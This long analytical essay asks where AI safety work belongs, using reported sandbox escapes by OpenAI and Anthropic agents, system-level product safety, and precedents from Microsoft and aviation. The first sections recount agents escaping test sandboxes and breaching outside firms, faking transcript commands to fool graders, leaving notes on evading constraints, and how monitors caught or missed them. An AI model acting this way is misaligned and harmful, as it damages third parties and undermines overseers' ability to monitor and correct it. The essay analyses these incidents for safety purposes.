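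METR's investigation had several limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the seven questions with METR in advance and could redact non-public information. It did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not run the main model themselves. Their remit did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the account of what was missing relies on OpenAI's own statements.

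### The missing precautions

These tests lacked most of the protections that OpenAI applies to its products. After the incident, the company estimated what effect each might have had.

| Precaution | During the tests | OpenAI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking work | Off, to measure the models' full ability | Would have flagged the high-risk answers |
| The product's standing instructions and surrounding software | Absent; the tests used simpler, generic instructions | Tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold |
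| A second model that reviews risky actions before they run | Absent | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs examined |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Not running on these tests | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

The classifiers had to be off because they block the skill that the test is meant to measure. Monitoring could have been used without making the test less accurate, since it can track an agent's work without changing it. Whether to include the product's standing instructions is harder to decide. Telling a model to stay within bounds may make it safer, but it may also lower its score and lead the company to underestimate what a criminal could get out of the model.

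The hundredfold reduction comes from preliminary experiments on a measure that OpenAI devised afterwards. Even if the figure is accurate, the reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. As a crude estimate, it would cut the 700 attackers to seven, and it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face credentials, which it then shared with the others.

According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI had built a monitoring system but did not use it on every training or test workload that involved tools. The company concentrated on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, where capable models could have access to tools, networks and sensitive systems. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* recounts what people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters.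 They said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of data.

The choice made sense if a sandbox test is about the safest thing a model can do. A hacking test is close to the least safe, since the company takes a model that is good at breaking into computers, removes its safeguards, asks it to break into something and gives it a very long time to try. OpenAI has since moved towards Korzekwa's position. In an 18 August update reported by Infosecurity Magazine, it acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

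### Breaches at other companies

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also got out of tests and into outside systems. Infosecurity Magazine reported that three companies were breached. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, observed similar behaviour in Anthropic's Mythos system within days.

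Anthropic's incidents all took place in external test environments. This complicates any scheme that assigns safety to the people who do each stage's ordinary work, because some testers work for another company. A testing firm can also serve several developers, so a fault in its set-up may affect all of them, even if they share no code. ITPro reports that Irregular, an Israeli testing firm, was involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, although OpenAI describes the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in as internal.

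Anthropic found that when a target is offline or a task has no solution, agents often look for other ways to complete it. It now wants outside testers to check whether each task is possible, run tests in hardened sandboxes with no internet access, and monitor the tests continuously. Checking whether a task is possible is tedious, and whoever writes the task is probably best placed to do it.

### OpenAI's replay test

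OpenAI later replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through an expanded monitoring system to see what better monitoring would have changed. In this system, small programs look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models read its reasoning and tool use. Investigating agents can then examine the whole transcript and decide whether to call a person. Business Today reports that the system produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents in the incident escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

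Thirty hours is plenty of time to stop a test, but OpenAI ran the replay on itself, using an incident it had already studied closely. The company acknowledges that it used hindsight to tune the monitor in its retrospective review to better recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. If the monitor in the replay was tuned the same way, the result is weak evidence that it would have caught the incident without that hindsight.

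The result also depends on which event is used as the starting point. The first breach was early on 11 July. Thirty hours before that was the evening of 9 July, when, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent broke out of its sandbox and reached the internet. An alert that evening would have given Hugging Face early warning, but it would have come too late to catch the wider problem at its start, since other agents had already reached the internet on 8 July and agents in training had done so in May.

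An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test, found the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Under the rules that OpenAI adopted afterwards, staff should pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. How well such a rule works depends partly on how many false alarms there are, which a replay of one known incident cannot measure. If a monitor wrongly flags one agent in a thousand and the company launches 50,000 agents in a week, staff will receive 50 false alarms that week. By the end of the month, they may be in the habit of dismissing alerts without investigating them.

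A monitor also needs trustworthy records. Because the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, they researched ways to falsify them. METR found clear evidence in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined that an agent had made one command appear in the record while running another. These were small trials, and the preparations for them remained visible. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may concern different sets of records, but METR found the alterations in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, and the monitoring depends heavily on this remaining true.

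A live case from September is better evidence than the replay, because nobody had tuned the monitoring system to that incident in advance. During training, a model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. According to Business Today, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. That is much better than nine days, although the model did get out and OpenAI is again the source.

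### Models that help to build other models

A company tries to keep a model away from other systems during testing, but gives it access to them in internal deployment, because a coding assistant is useless if it can't reach the code. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared an accident with an internal model to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and landing on people who were not passengers (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*).

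Some of the risk before release comes from people who might misuse the model. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public model's guardrails. A malicious employee could use a model to plan an attack or to pass its weights to a foreign government, and a thief who broke into the company's network might do the same. Insider risks like these are familiar, but a model can now give an insider far more capable help.

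The less familiar risk comes from models doing more of the research. Transformer reports that Claude writes over 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, and that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. A fault in a model that does this work can pass to the next model even if the first is never released.

Suppose the company has Linnet write the practice tasks and scoring rules for its successor. Linnet's own flawed training has left it with a habit of writing rules that are easy to satisfy, and the successor learns to satisfy them without doing the work. The same lenient rules produce the successor's excellent scores, which the engineers take as a sign that training is going well. Linnet's fault is now in a model that will go on sale, even if Linnet never does. This could happen without any scheming by Linnet if there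 is more code than people can read properly. Anthropic's backlog of unvetted training environments in the spring was a similar problem.

A model could also deliberately sabotage research by adjusting figures, burying an inconvenient result or steering researchers towards a dead end. This would be very hard to catch in a field where nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Transformer considers such behaviour more likely to arise from a model trying too hard to follow its instructions than from hostility. The public evidence for sabotage is slight. Sources told Reuters that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the Hugging Face attack, and leaving notes is very different from corrupting research.

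The evidence that one model's misconduct can help another is firmer. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI did not intend to release that model either. The company now plans to test the alignment of models it never sells, including those it uses as teachers in distillation, a method of training one model on the output of another. If it tested only its products, it would miss problems in the teacher and might find them in the model trained on its output only when it was too late to trace their source.

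Internal deployment also lets a company learn from a model's failures with little harm, provided that it acts on what it learns. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI instructed an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private. The model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and resumed using it internally. Iterative deployment is meant to produce this sort of correction, and here it happened while the model was deployed to employees instead of the public. However, OpenAI seems to have disclosed the episode at least ten weeks after it happened, so other developers had little chance to learn from it in time.

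### Were these ordinary security faults?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think it has little to do with AI safety in particular. On this view, careless companies connected hacking software to their networks, and good security practice would have prevented the harm.

Plenty of evidence supports this. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. They also used a service that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone, as Modal's chief technology officer confirmed in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. The September escape began with a misconfiguration. Anthropic describes its breaches partly as "a failure of operational security". OpenAI's security lessons are mostly old ones, such as giving each program only the access it needs, keeping systems separate and never relying on a single control.

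The sceptic is also right about the most visible harm, because an agent with no route out of its sandbox cannot break into another company, regardless of what it learned in training.

OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it was secure. The agents got past it by combining weaknesses that nobody had known about. When OpenAI repaired the shared system on 5 and 6 July, the agents found another way to the internet within about two days. An anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that the company always tries to patch such escapes but cannot patch everything a creative AI might do. Unlike ordinary software, these agents searched for gaps in their own container, and they started inside it rather than outside like an ordinary intruder.

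The reading also leaves out how much the agents' behaviour could vary within the same sandbox. In OpenAI's experiments, changing the instructions and surrounding software greatly reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure. During the incident, some agents read the message board, called what they saw unethical and left.

Anthropic blames its own security and two faults in its models. The first fault is recklessness, a willingness to do real damage to complete a narrow task. The second is what Anthropic calls motivated reasoning, because the models saw evidence that they were connected to the real internet and may have explained it away. The second charge is less persuasive because the models had been told in their instructions that the environment was simulated. A person given the same false assurance might also have been slow to stop believing it.

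The more tightly a company isolates a model, the less useful the model is. Agents often need software packages, and sometimes a browser, to be worth testing, and a model deployed internally needs access to the company's code. How a model behaves when it finds a gap in its isolation will therefore continue to matter.

Accepting the sceptic's view would mainly change who does the work. Security engineers would have to secure the training and testing environments before each run, which is still long before release. The sceptic can fairly reject the claim that only better alignment research could have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not connected it to these tests.

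## Safety after release and in products built on a model

After a model is released, other companies make many of the decisions about what it can read and do. Suppose the clinic-software firm builds a booking assistant on Linnet and sells it to a hospital. The firm connects Linnet to the appointment calendar and patients' messages, and instructs it to handle bookings and never give medical advice. To protect privacy, the firm gives it no access to medical records. A patient writes that her chest feels tight and asks to move Thursday's appointment to next week. Linnet moves the appointment and sends a confirmation.

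Linnet may not be at fault. It would advise urgent help if someone asked directly about a tight chest, and its maker tested this. The firm's instruction suppressed that warning. The instruction was sensible for a booking tool, and a hairdresser could use the same model with it without harm. In this case, though, Linnet lacked the records showing that Thursday's appointment was with a cardiologist. Because it had access to the calendar, its poor reply led to a missed examination. The patient also assumed that a person at the hospital would read her message.

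### Safety as a property of the whole system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. They were mainly concerned with misuse. For example, a phishing email tricks someone into opening a link to a malicious web page. The email itself is ordinary and the model never sees the web page, so a developer who wanted a model to refuse all phishing emails would have to stop it from writing emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards.

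Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in the places where attackers use its output, as with email scanners. They still saw red-teaming as useful for early warning of what attackers can now do, but not for testing whether a model can be misused, because any model can be.

In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Jeffrey Snover (2026), a retired Microsoft and Google engineer, argues more broadly that AI is a component and that only systems can be safe or unsafe. He compares AI to a hard disk, saying it makes no sense to ask whether a disk is safe. A hospital system that keeps the only copy of patients' records on one disk is unsafe, but one that uses the same kind of disk to store copies in three distant data centres may be safe. A model that can output only "hot dog" or "not hot dog" is harmless however clever it is, but the same model is not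 harmless when it recommends diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor.

He wrote the post after a workshop on STAMP, a method from safety engineering. Analysts who use it begin by naming the losses that the people affected would not accept. They then model the system as a set of control structures and look for hazards both in the components and in the interactions between them (*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). The hospital's accident came from an interaction, since every part did what its testers had checked. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider it backwards that, as AI components spread, the people who vouch for systems tend to shift their attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

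*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded part of this, agreeing that a model should refuse to make sexual images of children because such images are harmful however they are used. They originally listed intimate images of non-consenting adults as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person consented. A developer can still choose to block all nudity, because that prevents far less legitimate use than blocking all email would.

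Evidence from training strengthens the reply. Dangerous knowledge in a model's published weights carries over into every product built on it, and a habit of looking for whatever determines the score can too. The argument that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse also gets weaker as models take on more of a job. An agent that writes a phishing email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has the full context that a model drafting only the email lacks. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task, so missing context does not explain what they did.

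The comparison with a hard disk has problems too. An AI model might try to get around its safeguards, which a disk does not do. Copying data also works because disks mostly fail at different times, whereas three copies of Linnet would probably all mishandle the message about the tight chest. Snover accepts that AI components fail in strange ways and that engineers lack the error rates and thresholds they would need to design around those failures. He calls producing these measurements the most important unsolved problem in the area. Model makers would have to supply many of them, so his argument hardly relieves the makers of responsibility.

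### What downstream developers check

If safety depends on the whole product, much of the work falls to downstream developers. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) investigated how they handle it. The researchers interviewed 18 people who build software on existing models, and analysed 16 of the interviews because the other two contained nothing useful. They found most of the interviewees by contacting 667 Hugging Face users. They then surveyed 86 practitioners and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, by the concerns the interviewees had raised.

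The developers surveyed were well aware of the risks, and 97 per cent rated the content of fine-tuning data as a very or extremely important concern. They handled the risks quite differently from one phase to another.

| Phase | Practice | Interviewees who described it, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and choice of model | Reading about the model's risks | 5 |
| Preparation and choice of model | Examining what is in the datasets | 3 |
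| Preparation and choice of model | Working out who the users are and what is sensitive for them | 3 |
| Development and testing | Testing for failures | 14 |
| Development and testing | Repeatedly adjusting the model or system | 11 |
| Deployment and maintenance | Collecting users' feedback | 9 |
| Deployment and maintenance | Monitoring inputs and outputs | 7 |

Practice was weakest during preparation. Half of the interviewees trusted the companies that supplied their models, data or services to have taken precautions. One said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." In the hospital example, somebody might have asked at this stage what patients write in booking messages.

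Testing was common but uneven. Some developers tried a few random questions, while others combined automatic scoring with human review. Random questions often miss rare dangers. Suppose one booking message in 500 mentions an urgent symptom. A test on 200 randomly chosen messages has a 67 per cent chance of including none of these, but a hospital that receives 2,000 messages a week will get about four that mention one.

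Developers did even less after release. Of the practices in the survey, collecting feedback from users had the lowest average score, and 12.8 per cent of respondents never did it. Gao and colleagues suggest that many developers don't regard it as part of a software engineer's job. Several open-source developers released their software "as is" and rarely read what users said about it.

The developers gave several reasons for these gaps. In the survey, 79 per cent agreed that policies were hard to interpret. One interviewee's rules prohibited any "untrusted third-party library" without defining the term, so his team had to decide for itself what it meant. Among respondents, 85 per cent lacked suitable benchmarks, 83 per cent lacked staff, and 74 per cent lacked time and money. Poor documentation shared the highest score with the staff shortage. It is especially harmful during preparation, because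 developers cannot assess a model's risks without adequate records from its maker. But respondents agreed with nearly every obstacle listed, so the exact ranking probably doesn't mean much.

The finding about preparation has weaker support than the size of the study suggests, because it comes only from interviews with 16 people. The survey asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which left out monitoring and all the preparation steps in the table. Some interviewees may have done things they did not think to mention.

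The incident data give some indirect support. Survey respondents ranked irresponsible or unintended use as their least important concern, yet it featured in 30.9 per cent of the incidents. Developers might have prevented some of that use by thinking about users early on. Unreliable models featured in 50.3 per cent. These figures are not failure rates, because the database contains only reported incidents and also covers self-driving cars and other systems unlike the ones these developers build.

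Gao and colleagues deliberately studied ordinary software, and only two of their 16 interviewees worked on safety-critical systems. A hospital would expect far stricter engineering in a machine that delivers radiation. A booking assistant looks like office software, but people can gradually start using it in medical care without anyone deciding that they should. One interviewee raised the problem of people using AI software for medical purposes it wasn't certified for.

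### Missing standards and pressure to ship

Engineers and policy experts described similar obstacles at the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 people in San Francisco in November 2024. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), report that the lack of standards slows safety work and so makes it more expensive. Safety tools often duplicate one another or don't work together. These problems are hardest on developers who use open models, because companies that sell access to closed models usually include some filters.

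Safety tools also become outdated quickly as people find new uses for AI. Doctors have increasingly adopted speech-to-text software to write up consultations, and researchers found racial commentary, violent rhetoric and imaginary treatments in the resulting records. A filter designed for abusive chatbots might catch the violent rhetoric but could miss the imaginary treatments, because they look like ordinary entries in a medical record.

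The proceedings offer informed opinion and don't measure how common these obstacles are. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, co-hosted the meeting, and many of the participants build open models, so their preference for open, shared tools as a remedy is unsurprising. Their account of the obstacles is still credible, since it matches what Gao's respondents reported. François and colleagues consider safety at least as much a property of the system as of the model, but they call the safety of the underlying model "crucial" and tell developers to consult safety benchmarks when choosing one, the step at which Gao and colleagues found practice weakest.

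The developers in the firm probably write much of their code with an AI assistant, which adds another point where safety can be overlooked. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers chose from realistic tasks that did not mention security, such as writing the part of a website that lets users update their profiles. Bappy and colleagues report that none of the developers asked for security in their first instruction, even though all of them had just spent part of an hour discussing it. One passage in the paper instead gives the number who did not ask as 12 of the 14.

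Only two developers caught security flaws that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the AI's code accepted the user ID in a request without checking it, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. In the hospital's system, the same flaw could let one patient cancel another's operation. The other developer asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a type of attack he hadn't considered. Developers' experience did not reliably predict how well they did.

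Several participants described workplaces where pressure to ship quickly discouraged careful review, and one blamed executives who promote AI tools without understanding their weaknesses. The developers devised their own precautions, such as removing an agent's permission to write files or reviewing its changes one at a time. These precautions helped when developers remembered to use them, but employers had not made them routine.

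Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants lead developers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. Their study cannot establish this on its own, because nobody did the tasks without AI, and developers overlooked security long before these tools existed. One participant also said he would not have accepted such code in his real job. Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment they cite, in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

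### How each company assumes another has checked

Nobody in the hospital example has to be careless for the tight-chest message to go unread.

1. Linnet's maker tests it as a general assistant and advises customers to test it for their own purposes. It assumes that anybody building a product for patients will do so.
2. The software firm chooses Linnet partly on the maker's reputation. It checks that appointments land in the right slots and assumes that the maker has dealt with dangerous answers about health.
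3. The hospital asks the firm whether the product is safe and receives a summary of the maker's test results. It checks the data-protection terms and assumes that the firm has tried the assistant on real patients' messages.
4. The reception staff learn that the assistant now handles messages, so they stop reading them.

The summary the hospital received was accurate, but it described Linnet without the firm's instruction to stick to bookings. Nobody had tested how Linnet responded under that instruction when a patient mentioned a symptom.

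Snover blames both safety specialists and engineers. In his view, the specialists try to build safety into the model and hand it over with a certificate, while the engineers wait for the certificate before they proceed: "Both groups have outsourced their responsibility." Narayanan and Kapoor think the belief in safe models persists because it is convenient. If safety were a property of the model, its maker would be liable only when a safety guarantee failed. If safety depends on context, it is much harder to say who should answer for misuse.

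Better documentation would help, but companies can also use it to shed responsibility, which is how one of Gao's interviewees described disclaimers. If Linnet's documentation warns against clinical use, the hospital learns that the maker has not checked for clinical dangers, but it doesn't know whether anybody else has.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention the principle of the least-cost avoider, which assigns a duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In this case the firm could protect all its customers by sending every message that mentions a symptom to a nurse. The hospital would have to make sure that a nurse was there to read them. The maker could easily publish which instructions and tools it had used in its tests. The principle is less helpful when the firm that could most easily fix a problem lacks the staff to notice it, as many of Gao's respondents might. A simple precaution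 is to list each unacceptable outcome before the sale, with the name of the person who tested for it and the version they tested, so that a missing test for an outcome such as "patient reports an urgent symptom and nobody reads it" would be hard to overlook.

### Running the hospital assistant

Monitoring begins with deciding what to look for and who can see it. To the model's maker, the patient's message about a tight chest looks like a successful booking. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that detecting misuse afterwards is much easier than training a model to refuse it, because an analyst can study hundreds of requests from one account. That may help catch a hacker, but it does little for a patient who sends one innocent message, because only someone at the hospital is likely to recognise the danger.

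Suppose a nurse reads 100 randomly chosen messages out of the 2,000 that arrive each week. If Linnet mishandles all four urgent ones, the nurse has only about a 19 per cent chance of seeing any of them. The hospital therefore also needs a targeted check, such as a program that looks for words describing symptoms. It should keep the random sample because that may reveal dangers the program misses. Monitoring also creates a new store of private information. Some of Gao's interviewees masked personal details or kept data on their own premises. The hospital can mask names, but masking symptoms would prevent the nurse from recognising urgent messages.

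When the nurse finds a case, she needs somewhere to report it. The report should include the exact message, what the assistant did, the firm's instructions and the version of Linnet, because the same input can produce different outputs and Gao's interviewees found failures hard to reproduce. The hospital should send the report to the firm, which should warn its other customers straight away, and the maker should hear of it too. If the report stays with the hospital's own help desk, other clinics will have to discover the problem themselves.

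The firm might respond by telling Linnet to pass any message about a symptom to a nurse. This changes the product, so the firm has to test it again, running each test several times and including ordinary bookings as well as messages that have caused trouble before. If the new instruction diverts a fifth of all messages, the nurse will receive 400 a week and may start to skim them.

The maker can also change the firm's product by updating Linnet, even if the firm has not changed its own code. François and colleagues list protection from unexpected updates as an advantage of open systems, where developers control their own copies. A firm that rents access to Linnet should ask for the right to keep a fixed version until it has finished testing the new one. It cannot rely on the maker's tests alone, because a maker may discover a fault only after releasing an update, as OpenAI did with the version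 of GPT-4o it withdrew in 2025.

The hospital also needs to be able to stop using the assistant. Snover recommends fallback behaviour, routes to a human and circuit breakers, which cut off a failing component, though he admits that engineers are still working out what these should look like for AI. The hospital could turn off message handling and leave the calendar running, if it controls the switch and still has receptionists who can do the work. Switching the assistant off would not help patients who had already received a confirmation. Somebody would have to search the old messages for symptoms and phone the patients who had reported them, which is possible only if the hospital or the firm has kept the messages.

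## What other industries' experience shows

Software companies faced a similar choice about security more than twenty years ago. Microsoft asked its ordinary engineers to do security work in every phase of development, with specialists advising them and checking their work. This is probably the closest precedent for integrated safety, and Microsoft published figures on the results.

### Microsoft's security lifecycle

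In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, challenged all 50,000 employees to build more trustworthy products, as Microsoft recalled when it announced Windows Server 2003. The company sent most of its developers on a month-long course in secure programming, and work on Windows Server 2003 nearly stopped, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). Everyone who had contributed to the product also had to recheck their code and sign it off as secure. MCP Magazine's *Microsoft Exec Trustworthy Computing More than a Slogan* (2002) reports that this let the company investigate why a flaw had got through.

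According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, a permanent procedure called the Security Development Lifecycle followed in July 2004. Lipner and Howard (2005), two of the company's security specialists, describe how it works in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. When a team starts planning a product, a central security team assigns it an adviser. During design, the engineers do threat modelling, which means listing what the software has to protect, how an attacker might reach it and what would stop the attack. While writing the code, they scan it for common mistakes, review one another's work and do fuzz testing, which means feeding the program malformed input to see what breaks. Once the software is functionally complete, the team spends a period focused on security, reviewing old code as well as new.

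Two to six months before the software is finished, the central team does a Final Security Review. The reviewers attack major products as an outsider would, but they don't rely on this to find the flaws. If the attacks reveal many flaws, Lipner and Howard conclude that the earlier phases failed, and they want the product team to revisit those phases instead of just fixing what the reviewers found. An AI company could treat its evaluations the same way. If testers caught Linnet editing its tests, the engineers would go back to the scoring rule and ask how it got through.

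Microsoft kept the central team small so that product teams would solve their own security problems. It also exempted low-risk software, such as stand-alone games for young children.

### What the vulnerability counts show

Microsoft's figures, which come from a Microsoft progress report and, for Windows Vista, from Computerworld, are encouraging.

| What Microsoft counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
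| Critical or important security bulletins in the first 320 days: Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 |
| Bulletins for SQL Server 2000 in the 15 months before and after an update that followed a security push | 13 | 3 |
| Vulnerabilities in the first year: Windows XP, then Windows Vista | 129 | 66 |

The size of the improvement depends on what is counted. The first row shows a fall of 78 per cent, but Howard told an interviewer for Microsoft (2005) that Windows Server 2003 had 63 per cent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities than Windows 2000 in its first year. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003.

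None of these comparisons is an experiment. Microsoft did the counting itself. It had no severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it rated those bulletins afterwards. The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look. The SQL Server figures compare one product with itself, and some decline was likely anyway because engineers had already fixed the easiest flaws to find. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that their samples were small and that it was "premature" to claim proof.

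The timing of the work on Windows Server 2003 is a bigger problem for anyone who cites these figures in favour of early work. The security push came near the end of development, after the engineers had written most of the code. Lipner and Howard call the timing a historical accident and say that the push squeezed work that belonged in several phases into a short period. The final review also changed which features were switched on by default, which may explain part of the fall. Microsoft's best-known success therefore came largely from late clean-up work, although ordinary engineers did much of it.

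The first products to go through the whole lifecycle from the start came out in November 2005. Vista came later, so it is a better test of early work. Microsoft credited the lifecycle with reducing Vista's vulnerabilities, even though Vista contained more code than its predecessor. The share of vulnerabilities patched seems not to have improved, since 30 of Vista's 66 were still unpatched at the end of the year, against 54 of XP's 129. When some people called the Vista result a fluke, Howard pointed to similar reductions in SQL Server (Microsoft, 2008). Lipner later cited fuzz testing by an outside researcher, Dan Kaminsky, which is potentially stronger evidence because a tester can run the same kind of attack on old and new software.

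The figures make it plausible that Microsoft's software became safer when thousands of engineers took responsibility for security, but they are much weaker evidence of how much of the gain came from starting early. The company's leaders also had to nearly halt development of a flagship product for a month, which would be difficult for an AI company that expects a rival to launch within weeks.

### Do late fixes cost more?

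Many software engineers believe that a fault gets far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. A common claim is that a mistake in the requirements (the description of what the software should do) costs 50 or 100 times as much to correct once the software is nearly finished. If the same were true of AI development, early safety work would often pay for itself.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced the claim that software problems are harder to fix the later they are found. Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook and related work, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. One later article listed nine supposed studies of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were invented examples.

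They then tested the claim on 47,376 faults from 171 projects run between 2006 and 2014, including banking systems, aviation software and medical devices. Developers had recorded when each fault arose, when they removed it and how many minutes they spent finding it, fixing it and checking the repair. The table gives median minutes per fault.

| Where the fault arose | Removed at the first review | Removed when parts were combined and tested | Removed when the whole system was tested |
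|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Late fixes took somewhat longer, but times varied so much that almost none of the differences were statistically significant. The one exception was that planning mistakes took three times as long to fix if they remained until developers tested individual pieces of code. Even among the slowest repairs, the largest increase was threefold. Menzies and colleagues concluded that it is not a general rule that later fixes take longer, though this may be true in some kinds of project.

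These teams were unusually disciplined. All of them used a method in which developers check their own work against a list of their usual mistakes and colleagues then inspect it. Two of the study's authors worked for the institute that promotes the method. The teams removed 44 per cent of their faults before anyone wrote code, so the study can't show what happens when a team leaves all its checking until the end. Most projects were small, with a median of six or seven people working for about two months.

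The study has no data from after delivery, which is when delay should matter most. Participants from Toshiba and IBM had earlier reported that faults in large projects cost more than 100 times as much to fix after delivery, but they did not supply the data behind those figures. Menzies and colleagues also measured only the effort of repair, which leaves out the harm a fault can do before it is fixed, such as a theft through a security flaw that takes ten minutes to repair.

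A frontier model is closer to the cases the study left out, but that doesn't make the old rule of thumb reliable. Menzies and colleagues suggest that some early decisions may still be too expensive to change, such as the basic design of an aircraft carrier, while engineers can revise its lift controls fairly easily. In the training experiments, dangerous knowledge in published weights is more like the carrier's design, which is hard to change later, and sycophancy is more like the lift controls. An AI company therefore has to justify early work separately for each kind of fault, and it has no good basis for promising a fiftyfold saving.

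### What aviation and nuclear power do

Security engineers can usually patch a flaw after release, but a nuclear operator may not get a second chance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on disasters in industries like nuclear power and asks what AI developers have failed to learn from it. In many of the disasters, somebody had known about the danger beforehand, but the organisation had not acted.

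Organisations with good safety records tend to use redundancy. They give people partly overlapping duties so that one can catch another's mistake, and they fit equipment with backups. Redundancy can also cause problems, because two people with the same duty may each leave it to the other, much as the software firm and the hospital did with Linnet's booking assistant.

They also investigate incidents to improve the system rather than to punish somebody. Aviation and medicine have schemes that protect people who report problems, and *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses. An engineer who accidentally leaves a route out of Linnet's sandbox is more likely to report it if doing so won't end her career. Microsoft's rule that a named person must sign off every file can fit with this approach if the company asks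 that person what went wrong and then changes the training or the tools. If it uses the signature to decide whom to dismiss, it will probably hear about fewer mistakes.

Another practice is to give people the authority to stop an unsafe operation. A junior pilot may override a senior one when safety requires it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in the cold could cause the rockets to fail, but they could not stop the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to object achieves little unless the organisation has committed beforehand to stopping when certain objections are raised.

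*Challenger* also shows why small anomalies matter. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept a worrying condition because nothing bad has come of it so far. Reliable organisations treat each anomaly as information about the whole system. OpenAI's staff had a warning of this kind two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, when they found the agents' message board, but they let the test continue.

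Research on these practices is better at suggesting what to look for than at predicting how many accidents a given practice would prevent. Kroll and colleagues mention that the US Navy has lost one submarine since it began a programme to assure the quality of its hulls. The Navy had cut short the overhaul of that submarine, the *Scorpion*, and dropped safety-critical work to return it to service sooner. This is suggestive, but a single loss can't show how well a programme works. Most of the other evidence comes from studying disasters, and plenty of organisations have probably rushed their work or ignored a warning without a disaster.

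### Why a company cannot install a culture

Kroll and colleagues warn against turning these practices into a checklist, appointing somebody to run it and announcing a safety culture. Citing the sociologist Susan Silbey, they argue that engineers often treat culture like an operating system that a company can install. They say culture affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but people still have to take those actions, and existing pressures can weaken the culture.

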